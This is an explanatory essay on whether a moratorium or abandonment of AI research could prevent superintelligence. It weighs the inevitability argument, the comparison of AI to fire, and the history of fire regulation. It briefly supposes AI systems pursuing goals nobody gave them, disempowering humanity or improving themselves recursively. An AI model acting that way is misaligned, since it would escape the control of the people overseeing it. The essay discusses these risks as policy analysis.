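# Could Giving Up AI Research Prevent Superintelligence? The Inevitability Argument, the Comparison of AI to Fire, and the Feasibility of a Moratorium

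## What would be given up, and by whom

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but some of the people closest to the work expect that somebody soon will. Since the early 2000s a number of writers, and lately some legislators, have argued that the world should prevent this by giving up the research that leads to it. Others answer that nobody can stop technological progress, or that AI is like fire, so people should keep the technology and prevent its misuse. The two sides often have different proposals in mind, because "stop AI research" can mean anything from one engineer resigning to a treaty that binds every government.

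The word "superintelligence" now has several public meanings. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, gives the usual one, a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, and a much looser one. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His order keeps the old legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set. That definition includes spam filters, which nobody proposes to ban.

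A third meaning matters more because it might become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a bill that the American legislators Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a lower bar than greatly exceeding it, and AI is already ahead of humans in many fields, so a court might have to decide whether a model on sale today falls under the ban.

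### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce its errors. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, and the parameters are adjusted to make successful behavior more likely. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is called training compute and is written as a power of ten, such as 10^26 operations. Developers also need chips, data, researchers and methods. A halt could restrict any of these, though some are much easier to restrict than others.

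Chips offer governments the best leverage over AI development. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, observes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that frontier research, training and the running of finished models all depend on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. A government that controls a link in that chain can withhold what that link supplies.

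Carlsmith expects algorithmic research to be much harder to monitor or prevent than access to chips, because a few people can work on a better training technique without a building full of hardware. Such research also contributes a great deal to AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the faster progress, but it is consistent with the view that a halt aimed only at chips would leave a large source of progress unrestricted.

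Researchers can leave, or their employers can give them other work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models, some of them to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Data would be the hardest input to restrict. Companies guard the exercises they build for reinforcement learning, but anyone can collect much of the text used for pretraining.

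AI models now do part of the research themselves, which older proposals for a halt had no need to consider. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models produce most of the code at major AI companies. A halt that stopped all human researchers but let the models keep working on their successors would therefore be seriously incomplete. Anthropic has set a small limit on this work and will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

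### Five proposals

Three terms describe how much the parties would give up. *Abandonment* means giving up a line of research permanently; older texts call it relinquishment. A *moratorium* is an agreed or legally imposed halt, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. *Pacing* means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible. Who would give something up is a separate question, and people argue about roughly five combinations of the two.

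**One researcher or one company quits.** The standard reply is that somebody else will do the work. Amodei (2026) gives a version of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he explains why Anthropic exists, arguing that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a persuasive reply to a lone resignation, at least where the person who resigns is easy to replace. It doesn't apply to a halt that binds everybody, because nobody would be left to step in.

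**One country stops.** The clearest case is the Sanders and Casar bill, which combines abandonment with a moratorium. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, one of the two national efforts described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

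A country that stops alone may hand the lead to one that doesn't. That is an objection to stopping unilaterally, but not to a treaty that China had joined and was keeping. Anyone who rejects the treaty too needs separate evidence that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. Sanders and Casar evidently see the problem with stopping alone, since their bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere.

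**All countries stop all AI research.** Neither bill asks for this, but many critics seem to have it in mind when they list what a halt would sacrifice. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A world that gave up the whole field would lose that chance, along with better software for translation and for reading X-rays. A narrower ban would allow that software, but it might still prevent the cures, depending on how capable a system must be to find them. The critics' objection may therefore apply in part to a narrower ban, and they should say which benefits need which systems.

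**All countries stop only the work that leads to superintelligence.** Critics ask how to separate this work from other AI research. The same chips, methods and people produce a better coding assistant and a step toward superintelligence, and nobody can say in advance which one a training run will produce. This is a serious problem for a selective ban. A ban on all AI research has other faults, but it avoids this problem because it doesn't require sorting dangerous projects from harmless ones.

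**All developers slow down.** Amodei wants this, and says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan starts with steps a single company can take, moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph says that developers need to slow down. These positions are consistent because his main reasons against stopping are that authoritarian states might build AI first and that the benefits are great, and a moderate slowdown by whoever is ahead need not give up the lead or the benefits.

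One objection to pacing, which Amodei used to hold, is that the extra time would be wasted. He says that when people proposed a pause in 2023, it was unclear what anyone would do with the time, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong and the time would still be wasted, both pacing and a short moratorium are pointless. The objection doesn't apply to abandonment, because its supporters never meant to use it to gain time.

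Real decisions don't always fit one of the five. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a slowdown by one company. People may object to who decides on such a delay rather than to the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the AI industry police itself. His objection wouldn't apply to legislation that imposed the same delay on every company.

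### What a credible halt requires

Preventing superintelligence would require much more than slowing its development. A halt could credibly prevent superintelligence only if it covered everyone able to build it, others could verify that the halt was being followed, and it lasted as long as the danger did.

A moratorium would first have to cover everyone able to build superintelligence, because the danger does not shrink in proportion to the number of developers who stop. If five companies could build it and four give up, the fifth may still build it. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht makes the same point about pacing, warning that one major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. The number of developers a moratorium must cover also grows as chips get cheaper and methods spread.

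The parties also need verification, meaning ways to check that the others are complying. If a government stops but cannot show it, its rivals have a reason to carry on in secret, and their secrecy gives that government a reason to start again. Among companies, the leading idea is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with roughly an employee's access who can read internal records and investigate incidents. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for tools of this general kind, though Scott Singer describes the science behind them as "nascent".

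How long a halt can last depends on what escapes it. Carlsmith's argument is that as methods improve, whatever computing power lies outside the agreement becomes more potent, at least in the hands of people who have the improved methods. A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that some hidden project controls a fraction *f* of the compute that superintelligence would require with today's methods, and that each year better methods let developers reach the same ability with *g* times less. The project has enough after *t* years, where

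*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*).

If a halt on chips limits developers to one hundredth of the compute that superintelligence would need with today's methods, and methods double in efficiency every year, the halt would delay superintelligence by between six and seven years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the delay would be two years. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. But a halt on chips delays superintelligence for only a limited time unless it also slows research on methods or the parties keep lowering the amount of compute they allow.

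The danger may outlast a moratorium that ends on a fixed date, so the moratorium prevents nothing unless something has changed by then, for example because researchers have learned to build the systems safely. Carlsmith separates "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", in which some institution approves the next step once it is safe enough. He thinks green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries, since the inspectors would probably need to see trade secrets that no participant wants to share. Those who favour abandonment need only red-lighting, but they need it to last indefinitely.

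### The position in December 2026

No government had enacted a halt by the first week of December 2026. In September, Anthropic was ahead of its American rival OpenAI and "currently winning that AI race", according to Karpf, who is no admirer of its chief executive. Amodei wrote the same month that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. His November essay proposes a speed limit to keep this process from becoming complete. The US government responded with an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text on controls and auditing that includes no halt. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalized self-regulation. The Chinese government rejected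 calls to slow down. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British lawmakers asked their prime minister to back a ban, and the government answered that this was not the right approach. Sanders renewed his demand on the Senate floor on December 2. He plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026).

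There are three competing views on how to respond. The first is that nobody can stop technological progress, so a halt is futile. The second is that AI is like fire, and people should prevent its misuse but keep the technology. The third is that the world should halt work toward superintelligence, or at least slow AI down. People who hold these views disagree about whether the danger lies in what bad people do with AI or in the technology itself, and about whether humanity has ever given up a dangerous technology. They also disagree about whether rivals would stop too, whether anyone could verify and enforce a ban, what a halt would require giving up, and what its purpose would be.

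## The view that technological progress cannot be stopped

People who say that nobody can stop technological progress usually think that someone will always be willing to work on superintelligence, not that it will appear on its own. The steps of the inevitability argument are roughly as follows.

1. Superintelligence is physically possible, and whoever had it would find it extremely useful.
2. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, many people can take the remaining steps, so it makes little difference if some of them refuse.
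3. A group that refuses a useful technology loses ground to groups that adopt it, until it either adopts the technology too or gives way.
4. Nobody could prevent every group from doing the work without a degree of control that would itself be intolerable.
5. So somebody will build superintelligence, whatever anyone decides.

"Progress cannot be stopped" could mean that no halt can last forever, that nobody can even slow progress down, or that no single person, company or country can stop it alone. If no halt can last forever, permanently abandoning AI research is hopeless, but a thirty-year moratorium might not be. If nobody can slow progress down, trying to pace it is hopeless too. If the only problem is that no one can stop it alone, that is a reason to want a treaty.

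### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of the claim that technological progress cannot be stopped forever. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

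Bostrom's reason is that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as other fields advance. If every government stopped funding AI but kept funding physics, chip design and brain research, better instruments and understanding would keep making AI easier to develop, until a tiny effort was enough to finish it or somebody reached the same capability by another route. The hidden project in the previous section's arithmetic benefits in the same way, since better methods let it do more each year with its small stock of chips.

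The conjecture doesn't specify a date, so it is compatible with a delay of two centuries. Bostrom says we might attain some capabilities sooner by directing research money one way rather than another. He also thinks one could accept technology's large role in history and still hold that, if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time or not at all. The conjecture therefore supports the claim that no halt lasts forever, but not the claim that nobody can slow progress down.

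Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research does not effectively cease, so it leaves open a permanent halt to all research, which hardly anyone wants. A ban on superintelligence alone would let the rest of science continue, so the conjecture would still apply. The better reply is that the conjecture may be false. Bostrom says it would be false if people never developed some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general went on. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be such a case. Anyone who cites the conjecture against a permanent ban is therefore assuming that no such ban will hold, which is the point in dispute. Bostrom's reason for the conjecture shows that neglecting a technology is not enough to prevent it. Prohibition differs from neglect because people watch for violations, though watching gets harder as the forbidden work gets easier.

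### Inventions with several inventors

Most of the historical evidence for inevitability comes from inventions that more than one person made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on February 14, 1876. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, that nobody can know of it in advance, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

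The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, with a collection of 264 cases. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes this claim and gives one of his better pieces of evidence, which is that the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and other people made them again without knowing of his work. Merton thought that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because others heard about it and stopped working on it. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any discovery that nobody repeated counts as one that others would have made if they hadn't heard about it.

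In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to get around the small numbers by examining 12,564 widely cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that scored highly on a "disruption index". The index takes the number of later papers that cite the new paper but not its sources, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides the result by the number that cite either. A high score suggests that the new paper has replaced what it built on. Where several papers had replaced the same predecessor, Li and colleagues counted them as one multiple discovery. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within about a year of each other. Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples. Their method probably counts too many, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, but the conclusion agrees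 with the older lists.

Wartime physics offers a cleaner case, because the teams were hiding their work from one another. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, describes in *Convergence* (2010) how six isolated teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. A Japanese team came close. This is strong evidence, as Kelly argues, that the formula was inevitable at the time. Yet four of the six teams treated it only as theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built a bomb. Knowing how to build something was thus much more common than building it, and the building matters more for superintelligence because that is mostly what a ban would try to prevent.

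All this supports the claim that no single actor can stop progress. Kelly cites Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. Both parties could show a working model within six months of each other in 45 percent of cases, and within a year in 70 percent. Jaffe looked only at disputed inventions, so the gap for inventions in general must be longer. Still, in a crowded field, an inventor who quits on principle may delay the invention by less than a year.

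Multiple discoveries are much weaker evidence that nobody can slow progress. Merton explained why in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he argued against officials who wanted to save money by funding only one team per problem. He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others were trying and failing. If a funding policy kept reducing the number of people working on a problem, its solution might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

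A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that over a decade each of *n* researchers has a small, independent chance *p* of making some discovery. The expected number of discoverers is *m* = *np*, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − e^(−*m*).

With *m* = 3, the chance of discovery is 95 percent, and two or more people will probably succeed, so the discovery will look inevitable afterwards. If nine out of ten researchers leave, *m* falls to 0.3 and the chance falls to 26 percent. The remaining tenth would need a century to bring the chance back to 95 percent. The discovery still comes eventually, as Bostrom would predict, but far later.

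Li and colleagues found that the number of discoverers per discovery does not follow the pattern the model predicts, because a few discoveries have very many discoverers. This is probably because some problems attract many more researchers than others, which makes whatever directs researchers' attention even more important. Li and colleagues also say that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered in 1900, a delay of 35 years even though nobody tried to suppress it.

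The old cases may not fit all of AI equally well. A clever person could invent decimal fractions with paper or discover sunspots with a telescope. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which means that far fewer groups can attempt it, and *n* is small. Developing new training methods takes far less hardware, so it looks more like inventing decimal fractions. The history of multiple discovery is therefore a better guide to how methods will spread than to who will train the largest models.

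### Competition between groups

Multiple discovery explains why somebody will find out how to build a technology, but not why people who dislike it end up using it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his explanation military-economic adaptationism. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he responded to an old saying that technology doesn't force us to do anything and merely opens a door by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

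In his account, a new technology appears and many groups ignore it, but one group uses it to gain an advantage. The other groups eventually come under pressure, and they either adopt the technology or lose their resources to the group that has it. This can happen even if nobody wants it to. For example, a kingdom could refuse firearms only until a neighbor arrived with them.

Competition between groups is the best support for the claim that no single actor can stop progress, and it doesn't require technology to have a force of its own. The argument holds only if no binding agreement restrains the groups and the technology benefits the group that adopts it. People disagree about whether superintelligence would meet the second condition. If the likely result is loss of control, where an AI system pursues a goal nobody gave it, then the first group to build one gains no advantage.

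Two commenters made versions of this point under Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly everything.) Carl Shulman observed that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from building AI that would overthrow them, if they took the risk seriously. Matthew Barnett argued that a company cannot impose the risk of extinction on others the way a factory dumps waste into a river, because its founders would die too. He concluded that companies that seem trapped in a race actually have different estimates of the danger.

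I think many readers would say Barnett goes too far, since a company's founders bear only a tiny share of a harm that falls on billions but can expect a large share of the profits.

But his point about shared danger still holds, and it weakens the idea that competition rewards whoever builds first. However, the kind of competition Dafoe describes punishes a bad choice only after someone has made it. A government that wrongly expects to keep control of a superintelligence faces the same pressure to build it as one that expects this correctly.

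### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* that made "relinquishment" a term in this debate. He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which involves building machines at the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but Joy feared that small groups could one day misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the products could copy themselves. He proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

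The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, replied in several places and at length in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Part of his reply was that the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown exponentially for about a century, through two world wars and the Great Depression, and through several completely different kinds of hardware. If world wars and a depression barely affected the trend, a policy would seem to have little chance of stopping it. Kelly makes a similar argument in *Progression of the Inevitable*, where he counts trends that hold steady despite attempts to shift them as one of three types of evidence for inevitability.

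A smooth curve is weaker evidence of inevitability than it looks. During that century, governments and companies were spending heavily to make computers better, and chipmakers used the expected rate of improvement as a schedule. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had tried to slow progress instead. Progress in AI hasn't kept to one rate either, since Epoch AI found in 2024 that it had accelerated. If new methods and more investment can raise the rate of progress, that rate isn't a law of nature.

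Kurzweil also argued that a government would need totalitarian powers to enforce a ban, because dangerous technologies come from thousands of small advances in many industries, most of them harmless and useful, rather than from one project that could be closed. Even then, he argued, the least scrupulous people would continue the work underground, while the responsible researchers who might have built defenses would obey the law and stop.

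This argument says that a ban would do too much harm, not that a ban is impossible. Someone could accept it and still prefer a ban if the alternative were extinction. Whether enforcement would require a totalitarian state depends on what inspectors would have to monitor, and chips are easier to monitor than ideas. The warning about underground work also counts against the claim that nobody can slow progress, because people who work in secret cannot hire openly, publish or buy equipment in bulk, so they usually work more slowly.

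Kurzweil supported a "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would refrain from developing particular things, such as nanomachines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and continue with the rest of the field. He and Joy therefore agreed that people can decline to build something, but disagreed about how much people could give up before the consequences became unbearable. A ban on superintelligence falls somewhere between a ban on one design and a ban on a whole field.

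### Why rules and money would work in only one direction

The researcher Katja Grace asks people who think technology cannot be slowed whether they also think it cannot be sped up, which hardly anyone believes. Governments subsidize research because they expect more money to bring results sooner, and companies complain that regulation slows them down. If funding, the price of inputs and the law all affect the speed of development, then less funding, more expensive inputs and stricter law should slow it. Grace's everyday example of a slowed technology is medicine, where American drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. People seldom describe the industry as slowed down, perhaps because they have never known it otherwise.

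A single rich company can speed up a field, but slowing it down requires nearly all the leading developers to hold back, so a halt is harder to arrange than a boom. This is again a point about what one actor can do alone, and it gives no reason to think that a rule binding everyone would fail to slow progress.

Grace suspects that some people who say AI can't be stopped mean that decision-makers could slow it but will never have the will to. This political forecast may be right. AI differs from many technologies that people have restrained, because halting it would be expensive, would require several countries to act quickly, and would address a disaster that nobody has yet seen. But a politician who says "it can't be stopped" and means "we won't choose to stop it" presents a decision as a fact about the world.

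The word "progress" adds to the confusion. Grace objects that it can mean either more technology or a better life, and that people should not equate the two when the question is whether a technology will make life worse. Bostrom makes the same point and prefers the neutral phrase "technological development".

### Whether the belief makes itself true

If a claim of inevitability is partly a forecast of what people will decide, it can influence those decisions. A researcher who is sure that others will build superintelligence has less reason to refuse a job building it. An investor with the same belief has less reason to withhold money, and a legislator who thinks a ban is hopeless works on another bill instead. Amodei gives this kind of argument for Anthropic's existence. Whatever the argument's merits, founding Anthropic added another company to the race, and it has since taken the lead.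 Similarly, Kelly observed that every inventor he has known rushes to publish or patent before someone else does.

Sharpe objects that "'inevitable' is a choice, not a physical law." In a comment on his essay, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that when campaigners treat a moratorium as unrealistic, "we weaken our position and make that more true." Her criticism would also apply to Sharpe, who doubts that a pause on all frontier AI is feasible at the moment.

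How much the belief that AI progress can't be stopped matters depends on what the parties want. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both stop, but neither wants to stop alone. Each will stop only if it expects the other to, so whichever expectation they share comes true. In this case the belief is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and spreading it does harm. Now suppose each company would continue even if it knew the other was stopping, because it values a lead more than safety. Then its beliefs about the other make no difference, and only penalties or a change of mind about the danger would make it stop.

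Dafoe answers the objection by saying that a naive picture of what is possible hinders people who want to shape history, and that they should put their effort where it will have lasting effects. Shulman would have campaigners ask for an international agreement and be wary of intermediate goals that make a global deal only slightly more likely but leave the world much worse off if no deal is reached. Both offer advice about how to act when a halt might be impossible, but neither shows that it is. Elmore could accept most of this advice while still asking for more than she expects to get.

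### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a position between resignation and a ban, which he called differential technological development. Its supporters try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. They can grant that every important technology will arrive eventually, because they care about which arrives first. A world that gets good vaccines before engineered plagues is much safer than one that gets the vaccines afterwards, even if both end up with the same inventions.

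Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 2031 and adequate protection against it in 2035. The world would be exposed for four years. Delaying the danger by two years and bringing the protection forward by one would cut the exposure to one year. So even someone who accepts the completion conjecture can have a strong reason to slow AI down.

A delay helps only if it slows the danger more than the protection against it. For superintelligence, much of that protection would come from alignment research, which learns a great deal from studying powerful models. A rule that stopped new models could also stop this research. Amodei's view of the value of extra time has changed since 2023 for the same reason.

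Some supporters would change what people build as well as when they build it. Sharpe recommends a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that developers avoid building systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, though a system could have any two of them. Sharpe also recommends a plan by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to favor technologies that help people defend themselves.

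Kelly's evidence is a difficulty for all of these plans, because it suggests that people can't change the order in which technologies arrive. He argues that ancient societies on different continents, with little or no contact, developed technologies in much the same order. But the order is probably fixed only where one invention depends on another, as a cart depends on the wheel. Much cyber defense doesn't depend on superintelligence and could be developed first. Alignment research is harder to move earlier, because some of it may require studying systems close to the ones people fear, and nobody yet knows how close.

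## The view that AI is like fire, so that only its misuse should be prevented

Someone could reject the inevitability argument, believing that governments can stop AI research, and still want the research to continue. One argument for this position compares AI to fire. Fire warms homes and also burns them down, yet hardly anyone thinks humanity should have done without it. People who apply this reasoning to AI want to keep the technology and prevent only its misuse, meaning the harm people do by using it for bad ends.

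### Who has made the comparison

Executives and politicians often mention fire only to stress how important AI is. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said at Davos in January 2018 that he thought of AI as "more profound than electricity or fire". The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) reports that he added that people working with any technology have to learn to harness its benefits. He was still making the comparison five years later, and Fortune (2023) recalled his remark at a 2018 town hall that fire "kills people, too".

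In a speech in February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that nobody who first struck sparks from stone imagined that this would become the foundation of civilization (PMINDIA, 2026). He meant to encourage his audience. But if people can't foresee what a technology will lead to, they can't list its misuses in advance either, and a policy of preventing misuse depends on some such list.

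Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, writes in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI is closer to the discovery of electricity or fire than to the internet. He also proposes a body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Someone can therefore think AI is as important as fire without thinking that the law should only punish misuse.

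Ray Kurzweil, who argued against Joy's proposal for relinquishment, uses fire as an example of how technologies have always done both good and harm. In a 2014 essay for Time, he answered warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk by noting that fire "kept us warm but also burned down our villages". He repeated the point in an interview with Lev-Ram (2017), *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, and said that history shows technology has helped people more than it has hurt them. In the same answer he called AI a potential existential risk, one that could end humanity, so he wasn't claiming that AI is only as dangerous as fire.

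The clearest version comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He told VentureBeat in 2018 that when people ask whether he is for or against AI, he asks whether they are for or against fire. Everybody, he said, favors fire that heats a home and opposes arson. In a part of the answer that people often leave out when they quote him, he added that superintelligence would be much more powerful than fire, and that people could not safely learn to manage it by making mistakes, as they did with fire before they invented the fire extinguisher.

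In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traces the fear of AI to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave fire to humanity and suffered for it, and to *Frankenstein*, which Mary Shelley subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*. He grants that such stories have a use, since fire can burn down whole cities, but he thinks they ignore the much larger benefits. The myth doesn't fit his purpose very well, because in Hesiod's version the fire itself does no harm. Humanity suffers because Zeus is angry about the theft and sends Pandora as a punishment. The fear of AI could also be correct even if it has ancient roots.

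Aleks Jakulin, who runs a data company, draws the most detailed policy from the comparison. According to *Stop Policing AI's Thoughts. Start Containing Its Fires*, an automatically generated summary of a podcast with him published by 1oio, he argues that society regulates only the effects of fire, not fire itself, through fire codes, extinguishers and fire departments. He wants equivalents for AI, such as records of what AI systems did and ways to reverse it.

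### From the amplifier to the law

The argument starts from the claim, made by Tegmark in 2018, that technology is neither good nor bad and amplifies people's ability to do both good and bad things. An AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair them could also find those flaws for a thief. A ban would take the model away from both, and there are far more engineers than thieves. The argument concludes that the law should punish the thief rather than restrict the model.

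Each step is plausible, but the amplifier claim doesn't by itself show that people are better off with the technology, because a technology can amplify harm more than good. Suppose that without the technology people do 10 units of good and 1 unit of harm, a net gain of 9. If the technology triples the good and multiplies the harm by 20, the net gain is 30 − 20 = 10, so keeping it is barely worthwhile. If it multiplies the harm by 25, the net gain falls to 5 and people would be better off without it, even though the good still exceeds the harm. But if the law prevents half of that harm, the net gain rises to 17.5, and keeping the technology is clearly right. So the case for keeping a dangerous technology depends heavily on how much of its misuse the law can prevent. The calculation also assumes that people survive the harm and can still enjoy the good.

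The view that misuse is the only danger also assumes that AI systems will do no serious harm unless somebody directs them to. Andreessen is confident of this because he thinks AI has no goals and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive. Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, gives a different reason in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and he worries much more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. The two reasons are hard to reconcile, since an AI that valued humanity would have something very like a goal. If both are wrong, a law against misuse would do little to prevent loss of control.

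Tegmark has also argued against giving up technology in general. In Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about his 2017 book, he called stopping technology unrealistic and "a suicide recipe", because an asteroid, a supervolcano or something else would eventually wipe out a humanity that had stopped improving its tools. This is a good argument against giving up technology forever, but a very weak one against a fifty-year moratorium. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests that natural disasters have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in any century. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, as Franzen reports. Even someone who thought Hubinger's figure a hundred times too high would still consider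 AI the larger risk. Some defenses against natural disasters also don't require superintelligence. For example, NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

### How people made fire safer

The history of fire is the best evidence for this view, because people made fire much less dangerous without giving it up. Punishing arsonists was only a small part of how they did it. Arson has been a serious crime in England since the Middle Ages, and the Criminal Damage Act 1971 allows a life sentence for it. But most fire deaths are accidental, and a law against arson doesn't prevent accidents such as a candle setting fire to a curtain.

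The Great Fire of London began by accident in a bakery in September 1666 and destroyed about 13,000 houses. A French watchmaker named Robert Hubert confessed to starting it, and the authorities hanged him, although he seems to have reached London two days after it began. His execution didn't make anyone safer, but the Rebuilding Act that Parliament passed in February 1667 did. It required outer walls of brick or stone and set their thickness for four classes of house. James I had ordered Londoners to build in brick some sixty years earlier, but many builders had ignored him. The new Act provided for surveyors to check the work, and a builder who broke the rules could be made to pull the house down. London hasn't had a peacetime fire on that scale since.

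Financial incentives also changed behavior. Medieval English law could make householders pay when a fire escaped from their property, even if a servant or guest had started it. In the eighteenth century Parliament protected people from lawsuits over purely accidental fires, and by then owners could buy insurance. Nicholas Barbon, who opened a fire insurance office in London around 1680, charged twice as much to insure a timber house as a brick one. This gave owners a reason to choose brick even where no law required it.

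Insurers also ran fire brigades. After a warehouse fire in Tooley Street in 1861 caused them heavy losses, they asked the government to take over, and Parliament set up a public brigade for London in 1865. Firefighting suits public funding because a fire left to burn in an uninsured house can spread to the insured house next door.

Electricity became a new source of fires in the late nineteenth century, and American insurers responded by paying for tests. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment and published lists of products that met its standards. The first National Electrical Code set rules for wiring in 1897. Manufacturers could often still sell unlisted products legally, but insurers and building inspectors were less likely to accept them.

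Fire deaths have fallen substantially since the 1970s. Official British statistics record roughly a thousand in 1979 and a little over 300 a year by the mid-2010s. In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association, which writes many of the country's fire codes, estimates that deaths fell from about 7,400 in 1977 to under 4,000 in 2023. The population grew by half over that period, so the risk per person fell by about two-thirds. Reported fires in the United States also fell by more than half, which suggests that much of the improvement came from preventing fires rather than putting them out faster.

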